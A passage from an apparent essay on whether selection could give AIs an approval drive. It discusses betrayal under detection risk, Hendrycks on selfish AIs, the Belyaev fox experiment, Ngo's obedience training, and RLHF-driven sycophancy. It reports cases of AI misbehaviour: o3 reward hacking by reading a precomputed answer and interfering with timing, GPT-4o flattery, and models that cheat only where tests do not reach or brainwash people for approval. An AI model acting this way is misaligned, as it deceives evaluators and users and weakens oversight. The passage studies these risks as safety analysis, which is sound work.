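
| How often the agent judges correctly | 1% chance of detection | 3% chance | 6% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −9.6 | −16.8 | −27.6 |
| 95% | 3.2 | −4.4 | −15.8 |
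| 99% | 13.4 | 5.5 | −6.4 |
| 100% | 16.0 | 8.0 | −4.0 |

Better forecasts therefore do not always lead to more betrayal. If an agent's forecasting accuracy improves from 95% to 99% while detection in the safest cases rises from 1% to 3%, the agent still benefits from betrayal, slightly more than before. If detection rises to 6% instead, the agent won't benefit even with perfect forecasts. A longer life also discourages betrayal, because the agent has more to lose if caught. If it lost 200 instead of 20, even a 1% chance of being caught would be too high.

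An agent could also dislike betrayal so much that it never considers it. Such an agent does better than a planner that overestimates how accurate its forecasts are, for example one that is right 90% of the time but believes it is right 99% of the time. This is the weak-planning argument again. But a planner that knows how accurate it is would stay honest wherever the table shows a loss from betrayal, and betray its partners wherever it shows a gain. That planner never does worse than the agent with the drive, and sometimes does better.

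When detection is good, a dislike of betrayal therefore neither hurts nor helps an agent. With a 6% chance of detection, both agents are always honest, so selection favors neither. With a 1% chance, the scrupulous agent gives up as much as 16 and falls behind. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on “Can goodness compete?”*, looks for disadvantages of this kind, which good values would have in any competition because of what they are.

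This changes if partners can detect motives as well as acts. Suppose every honest deal is worth 2 to each side. Partners who can see that the planner would cheat in the 20 safe cases refuse those deals, so it makes 80 deals and gets 160. The scrupulous agent makes all 100 and gets 200. This is Frank's argument about conscience, and it could apply more strongly to AIs than to people if AIs can inspect one another's networks. Millidge thinks mind-reading would make values unnecessary, but it could also give an advantage to agents that have them.

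Even then, partners would select agents that reliably refuse to cheat, whatever the reason, and wanting real approval would not be enough for an agent to be selected.

### Would the motives resemble ours?

In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), Soares argues that kindness was only one of many ways to get the benefits it brought our ancestors. Kind people had more children, presumably because they found it easier to form alliances and win trust. An agent that cares about no one could also win trust by building a long record of honesty, letting others see how it thinks, or immediately merging with its allies.

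Soares thinks that even if a mind did come to care about its partners, the way it cared could differ greatly from ours. It could differ in how far it adopts another's goals, how long it stays patient, which kinds of cheating it notices and how it protects itself from fakers. Evolution settled these details for humans in one particular environment and with one kind of brain. A reader who replied to Millidge similarly suggests that other tool-using animals might have evolved social instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's.

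Empathy is Soares's main example of how much the brain could matter. People may understand others with the same machinery they use to understand themselves, so the thought of someone else's pain could easily cause them pain. An AI might have nothing that corresponds to pain, or might represent people in a completely different format from the one it uses for itself. The same training could then fail to produce empathy. Soares offers this as a plausible hypothesis about the brain and does not claim that AIs will definitely lack empathy.

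Millidge replies to this kind of argument by pointing out that many mammals show affection, play and get angry, and that cooperation has evolved independently many times. But mammals inherited similar brains from common ancestors, so they are weak evidence about minds with a different design. The independent cases are better evidence, but mostly of cooperative behaviour, which even bacteria show without wanting approval.

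The simulations also give Soares some support, because small differences in the task or in early luck can evidently lead to different social behaviour. Wang and colleagues' two apple games produced social rewards with different structures, and Floreano and colleagues' robots came to signal food in some populations and poison in others, even under identical conditions.

Soares also expects kindness to be unstable in an AI that examines its own motives. Such an AI might be kind to the people it deals with, but decide when thinking about game theory in general that kindness is often a mistake. It could then remove its kindness and get the same benefits by other means. Or it might notice that it is kind only to people in front of its camera. A human who noticed this inconsistency might become kinder to distant strangers, but the AI could drop kindness altogether.

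An approval drive could change how this reflection goes. Byrnes thinks people mostly endorse the desires that would impress those they admire. An AI with an approval drive might therefore keep its kindness if the people it admired valued kindness. If it admired hard-headed game theorists, it might drop kindness even sooner.

### Building the drive in

If competition won't produce an approval drive, developers could try to build one in. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes works out what this would take for a future AI that learns the way he thinks the human brain does. He would include drives for sympathy and approval, and leave out the drives to hurt enemies and pick fights with them.

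The AI would first need concepts for human feelings that its reward function could detect. It might form them by watching many hours of video. Programmers would then have to find the right concepts in its network and label them. The AI would also have to pay attention to people, so Byrnes suggests built-in detectors for things like faces and speech, and perhaps a small reward for noticing them. Finally, it would need experience of being judged. A person might give it a problem, see the solution and say "great!", and the AI would find that person's pleasure rewarding.

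Nobody has built such a system, and Byrnes says he has no good way to get the detailed model of human emotions that would help. He also admits that companies might not want to include the drive, even if they knew how.

### When nobody can impose a penalty

The betrayal example assumed that a cheat loses 20 if others find out. An agent so powerful that nobody can punish it or refuse to deal with it loses nothing, so a pure planner with that much power would betray others whenever it stood to gain.

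Evolution under such conditions would probably not produce much conscience. Hardly any norm internalisation evolved when Lozano and colleagues let early winners keep winning. But an AI might get an approval drive from its developers, or from an earlier period of equality, and become powerful later. Byrnes was unsure whether the drive would survive this, and set out his thoughts as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist.

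His pessimist thinks that approval gets people to cooperate only because they have similar amounts of power and might catch one another. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could think of lies nobody could catch, and then nothing would stop it from lying. It might also find easier ways to get approval than earning it, such as brainwashing people into admiring it.

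The food-sharing example shows how this could happen. An agent with w = 2 that shares without being repaid scores 2 + 2 = 4. If it can keep all its food and manipulate its neighbour into approving anyway, it scores 3 + 2 = 5. A higher w would not remove manipulation's advantage, because it raises both scores equally.

Byrnes's optimist replies that approval also leads people to take pride in their virtues, which works differently. Some people care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and they can't gain anything by brainwashing a cartoon character because it doesn't exist.

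The pessimist doubts that such pride can last without real approval and disapproval, since people tend to behave erratically or badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for about 30 years and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. One leader is weak evidence, and Byrnes notes that Lee's power was not absolute. The optimist also hopes that designers could adjust whatever makes people need approval and disapproval from others.

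The pessimist thinks the need is more fundamental than that. If an AI keeps learning from people's reactions, it will eventually reach situations, perhaps involving new technology, where those reactions no longer match what its designers meant to reward. If it stops learning from them, its old sense of what people approve of will gradually lose its meaning as the world and the AI's understanding of it change. Byrnes finds both possibilities unacceptable and has no solution.

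The optimist's best argument comes from a closer look at the fear of being caught. Byrnes notices that he worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind. Yet he is hardly bothered by openly disagreeing with someone who will think less of him for it, as long as he is confident he is right. He concludes that he is mainly protecting his picture of himself as honest, and that other people's reactions matter less than he first thought.

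The dialogue does not discuss one weakness of an imagined audience, which is that people can replace it, even if it is a cartoon character that nobody can brainwash. A reader of Byrnes's 2025 essay describes deliberately choosing a new fictional character and imagining its approval. The reader then began to feel proud of acting selfishly, after almost never having felt that way before. This is one person's report, but an AI that could edit its own mind might find the same change much easier to make.

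Byrnes concludes that motives can survive extreme differences in power, but "it's not automatic". He thinks the result depends on how pride forms. A man might become a proud wine expert because the people he admires love wine, or because he loves wine himself and so comes to admire others who do. Byrnes prefers the second route for an AI. An AI that hated confusion and enjoyed understanding things might come to admire people who explain things honestly, and then take pride in giving honest explanations itself.

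He is wary of the first route because an AI that wanted a particular person's approval would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest. All its rewards would come from pleasing that person, and only some from telling the truth.

Byrnes is still unsure how the second route works in people, and the pessimistic voice in his own writing calls the plan a "convoluted Rube Goldberg" scheme. If it did work, he imagines the AI as a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" that keeps telling people they are wrong even when they want it to stop, so it would not be especially eager to please.

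## Would such a drive extend to what humans want?

Competition can favour caring about someone's opinion only if that opinion affects how many copies an agent leaves. If other AIs' opinions had this effect and humans' opinions did not, AIs could become eager to please one another but remain indifferent to humans.

| Who judges | How their opinion affects which AIs persist | What they mostly see |
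|---|---|---|
| Users | They keep using a system or switch to another | Its answers |
| Companies | They decide which models to develop, sell and retire | Sales, usage and test results |
| Evaluators | Their scores can steer training or delay a release | Behaviour in tests |
| Other AIs | They can help or avoid an AI, and may come to design its successors | Its actions, perhaps its internal workings |

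These judges can disagree. A user may enjoy flattery that an evaluator would mark down, and a company may care mostly about whether the user comes back. Some people affected by an AI have no say at all. If a landlord buys a program to screen tenants, whether the program spreads depends on the landlord's opinion and hardly at all on a rejected tenant's.

### Why selection might favour selfish AIs

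Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that natural selection will tend to make AIs selfish. He starts from three conditions for natural selection set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AIs meet all three, because developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones and imitate those that succeed.

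Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an AI's own information at others' expense, whether or not the AI intends it. An AI that takes over people's jobs can be selfish without knowing what a person is. He also calls AIs selfish if they are generous to one another but not to humans. An AI with a strong drive to please other AIs would therefore fit his prediction.

His argument relies heavily on competition between companies. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a rival tells its AI not to get caught. The rival's AI has the same options and a few more, so it will sometimes do better, and other companies will copy it. Companies that carefully check their AIs' decisions will also tend to lose to those that save money by not checking.

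Hendrycks then considers whether the mechanisms that usually produce cooperation would lead AIs to cooperate with people. Reciprocity works only if people have something to give back. Suppose an AI gives up 1 to help a person, but is so capable that the returned favour is worth only 0.5 to it. The chance of meeting again would have to exceed the ratio of what the AI gives up to what it gets back (c/b), which is 2, and a probability can't be higher than 1. Hendrycks compares this to how rarely people cooperate with ravens.

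Kinship would lead AIs to favour one another over us, because they are much more similar to one another than to any human. Competition between groups would favour mixed groups of humans and AIs only if the humans contributed more than they used up. Hendrycks allows that AIs might become more moral as they become more intelligent. But this would protect us only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs act on them. For example, an AI that wanted as much pleasure in the world as possible might decide to replace us with digital minds that need less space and energy.

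The argument from missing conditions is strongest for AIs that no longer need people. As long as people own the computers and choose what runs on them, an AI that pleases them continues to exist, which is worth far more than 0.5. Hendrycks worries that competition will push people to give up this control. As a remedy, he considers building AIs that can't function properly unless humans are doing well, but he expects selection to eventually favor AIs that get around this dependence.

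### AIs as a domesticated species

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's three conditions. Many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed dogs that attacked them or kept those dogs from breeding. Natural selection reliably produces selfishness only when it is blind, meaning that no one chooses which traits to keep.

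Boudry and Friederich define a population as domesticated if people control its reproduction. AIs met this definition when the two were writing, because people decided which systems to develop and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. AI companies also borrow ideas from one another and redesign systems from scratch, whereas evolution mostly works through small changes within separate family lines.

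Hendrycks doesn't think the distinction between natural and artificial selection helps much here. People under competitive pressure choose whatever keeps them competitive, so in his view the pressure determines their choices. Boudry and Friederich answer with the example of aviation. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers, regulators and courts punish airlines for accidents. Security failures exposed by the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 helped to bankrupt Pan Am.

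They accept that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has so many uses and engineers understand it less well. But they point out that farmers bred crops and livestock for thousands of years without knowing about DNA, and still chose which traits to keep, though they occasionally bred poisonous potatoes.

The aviation example depends on harm being visible to people who can act on it. Plane crashes make the news. If an AI makes its users slightly too sure of themselves, they may never notice and may even prefer it, so the company would not lose business.

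Domesticated AIs could still be dangerous. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army might want AIs that are good at killing. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs would be very dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power and money. They think very advanced AIs would be more likely to plan their own development than to leave it to blind selection. That might not help us, because AIs that bred other AIs would choose traits to suit themselves rather than us.

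### Foxes that compete for attention

The best-known attempt to breed animals for their attitude to people began in Siberia in 1959. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes how the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started with 30 male silver foxes and 100 vixens, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia. Every month, an experimenter offered each pup food while trying to stroke it. When the foxes were seven or eight months old, the team scored them for tameness and chose the next generation's parents by that score alone. In later years, the team let no more than about 5% of males and 20% of females breed. The foxes received no training and spent most of their lives in cages, so they had little chance to learn to like people.

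The team found that about 35% of the variation in the foxes' defensive reactions was genetic. To estimate how much a trait will change in one generation, breeders multiply this share by the difference between the chosen parents' average and the population's average. If foxes average 4 on a ten-point tameness scale and the chosen parents average 7, their offspring should average about 4 + 0.35 × 3 = 5.05.

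By the sixth generation, a few pups were so friendly that the researchers had to add a new category, the "domesticated elite". These pups whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters like dogs. The sixth-generation figure below comes from Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, and the others come from Trut.

| Generation | Share of elite foxes |
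|---|---|
| 6 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 35% |
| 30 to 35 | 70–80% |

The foxes' bodies changed too. By the 15th generation, their stress hormone levels were about half those of wild foxes, according to *The silver fox domestication experiment* (Dugatkin, 2018). Breeders also selected a separate line for aggression, and *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* describes these foxes as difficult to handle, so the foxes' behavior depended on what the breeders wanted.

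Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) show in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* that the original foxes' ancestors came from fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late 1800s. A photograph from 1922 shows a farmer there holding a fox in his arms. This history contradicts Dugatkin, who treats the original foxes as more or less wild. Some of the floppy ears and white patches that made the Siberian foxes famous had appeared in Canada first. Because the experiment started with few animals, chance could explain other physical differences.

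Researchers still disagree about whether domesticated species share a typical set of physical traits. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* argues that Lord and colleagues' criteria are too strict, while Lord's group maintains in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that the evidence is insufficient. Lord's group does not dispute that the foxes' friendliness is heritable, but its criticism suggests that selection for tameness worked quickly because some foxes were friendly before it began. When Belyaev tried to breed wild river otters, few reproduced in captivity and that experiment ended.

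Language models may be more like the foxes than the otters, since they start with friendly habits from human text.

In the fox experiment, people decided which animals would breed, and the foxes came to want attention from people. They were not always friendly to each other, though. When Trut's team tested pups in groups, the pups snarled fiercely at one another as they competed for the handler's favour.

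Wanting attention from people is very different from wanting what they want. The team scored foxes on how they reacted to a hand, not on whether they obeyed. Selection for tameness can also leave an animal's other motives unchanged. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* describes how researchers selected red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, for reduced fear of humans. The birds became calmer but were just as keen to perch and bathe in dust.

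### A worker that has to listen

In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed selecting for obedience itself. He thought developers might create general intelligence by training many agents together in rich simulated worlds. In *Multi-agent safety*, he worried that these agents would develop lasting motives that had been useful in training, such as gathering resources. One of them might then run a company well only until it had enough power to keep the proceeds.

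His first idea was to have people give instructions inside the simulation and to reward agents heavily for following them, especially when the instructions went against what the agents already wanted. One reader objected that agents might obey only to stay alive, and stop once they left the simulation. Another problem is that agents could fake instructions, for example by climbing a tree and shouting "bring food". Successful agents would learn to ignore commands that didn't look exactly like those they were used to, and might later ignore real ones.

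Ngo's next proposal was to make obedience useful by dividing each task between two agents:

1. A planner receives detailed instructions for a task that is too complicated for it to do alone.
2. A worker gets the same reward as the planner but never sees the instructions. It receives only short commands and feedback from the planner.
3. The pair practises a very wide range of tasks, so the worker benefits from learning to infer what the planner wants.
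4. The planner's instructions and rewards change partway through a task, so the worker has to keep listening.
5. Each worker serves many planners, so it doesn't just learn the habits of one.

The aim is to produce a worker with no goals of its own. For any goal it might acquire, there should be some tasks where pursuing that goal works less well than obeying.

Suppose an obedient worker averages 8 points per task because it sometimes misunderstands its short commands. Another worker always collects tools first, and scores 9 when tools are useful and 0 when the planner needs them left alone. If the planner needs them left alone in one task in ten, the tool collector averages 8.1, so training favours it. If the planner needs them left alone in two tasks in ten, the tool collector averages 7.2, so training favours the obedient worker.

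The designers would need enough such tasks for every tempting goal. They would also have to deal with a worker that collects tools unless the planner forbids it. In the second case, this worker would average 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 8 = 8.8, so it would beat both others while still wanting tools.

Ngo suggests three further ways to encourage obedience. The first is to specialise the agents so that only the planner can see most of the world, which gives the worker little reason to overrule it. The second is to make most knowledge easier to learn from others than to discover alone, for example by giving agents a permanent record they can read and write to. This resembles Simon's argument that docile people benefit from being taught. The third is to set tasks that require many agents to coordinate, so that an agent acting alone would achieve little. Agents might then learn to punish those that disobeyed.

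He worries most that workers would learn to obey artificial agents in general, but not people. He would include people in some of the training, but expects their time to be too expensive for more than a small part of it. If people gave 1% of the commands, a worker that obeyed every artificial planner and ignored every person would average about 7.92 instead of 8, so training would barely penalise it. A reader added that a planner and a worker might replace English with a code of their own. The worker might then not understand people's commands.

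The program also rewards the worker for completing tasks rather than for obeying, so the worker would probably become less obedient if it later kept learning in a world where it did better alone.

### Selection by approval

Many developers already train language models on people's approval. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and further training makes the language model more likely to give answers that the second model scores highly. Different ways of answering compete, and those that people like become more common, although nothing reproduces.

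Suppose a model flatters the user in 10% of its answers, and raters prefer a flattering answer to a frank one 60% of the time. In each round of training, we draw pairs of answers at random and keep the preferred one from each. If p is the share of flattering answers, the share in the next round is

p' = p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.6 = p + 0.2p(1 − p)

Flattery rises from 10% to 11.8% after one round, passes 50% in the 12th and reaches 90% in the 22nd. A mild preference for flattery among the raters is enough to produce this result, even if nobody intends it.

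OpenAI had this kind of problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explains that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes helped weaken the signal that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in trials seemed to like it.

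*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the flattering answers higher and were more willing to use the model again. Competition for users would therefore favour the flattering model, even though it made them less willing to resolve their conflicts.

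Automatic tests can go wrong in a similar way, by passing an agent that hasn't done what the testers wanted. METR, which evaluates AI models, describes several cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one, METR asked OpenAI's o3 model to make a program run faster. The model instead found the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with the timing.

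Selection can favour behaviour that looks good in tests even if the AI doesn't want anything or plan the behaviour, just as it gave some harmless insects the colours of wasps. Boudry and Friederich argue that explaining selfish AIs by their ability to deceive evaluators is circular, because an AI would deceive evaluators only if it was already selfish. This is a good objection to stories about scheming AIs, but this kind of selection doesn't require an AI to be selfish first.

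Suppose developers have 100 candidate models. Eighty are honest, 15 cheat openly, and five cheat only in situations that the tests don't cover. If the tests remove every open cheat, the hidden cheats rise from 5% of the candidates to nearly 6% (5 of 85). Repeating the same tests would never remove them. Hendrycks makes a similar point about people, citing Boehm's observation that bullies who restrain themselves when they might be punished still pass on their inclinations.

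Selecting foxes for real tameness was easier than selecting AIs for a real drive to do what humans want would be. A fox pup didn't know that anyone was scoring it, and could hardly have faked calm in monthly tests for half a year. A capable AI may recognise a test and behave differently in it.

We therefore cannot infer what a model wants from its high ratings. It might want users to do well, it might want their approval, or it might have habits that earned approval in training. To separate the first possibility from the others, we could look at cases where people approve of the wrong thing. If a user proudly shows a model a business plan that will ruin them, a model that cares about the user's welfare should warn them, even if it has learned that the user will be annoyed. To separate a wish for approval from a habit, we would need the same test as in the food-sharing example.

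### Who is worth pleasing?

Even a real approval drive needs some way to pick out whose approval matters. In foxes, experience partly determines this. Pups form bonds most easily between the time they begin to explore and the time they start to fear unfamiliar things. Trut reports that this fear appears at six weeks in ordinary farm foxes but at nine weeks or later in the selected ones. Selection therefore gave the pups longer to get used to whoever was around, and the experimenters made sure that this included people.

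Ngo suggests that humans would probably feel more broadly altruistic if our ancestors had often cooperated with many other species. Similarly, an AI that dealt with both people and other AIs throughout its training might come to care about both, whereas one that dealt with people only at the end might treat them as just another part of its environment.

The people whose wants and opinions matter to us change over time. Someone who changes jobs soon starts to care what their new colleagues think and gradually stops caring what the old ones think. In Byrnes's account, how much we care about a person's approval depends on how friendly we feel towards them and how important they seem. Reasoning can also change whom we care about. The philosopher Peter Singer describes how people have slowly extended moral concern from their family and tribe to other nations and races, and some now extend it to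 animals.

But people's concern for animals is mostly sympathy. Someone who gives up meat for the sake of cows does not usually want cows to admire them. An AI might keep us healthy and calm, as a kind farmer does with a herd, without asking how we want things to be run.

The AI would care about our opinion only if it found us important as well as friendly. Suppose it gives people 1 for friendliness but only 0.3 for importance, because it mostly deals with AIs that are far more capable. It then gives our approval a weight of 0.3, which is too low for it to share food with us without being repaid. If it gives other AIs 1 for friendliness and 2 for importance, it will keep sharing with them.
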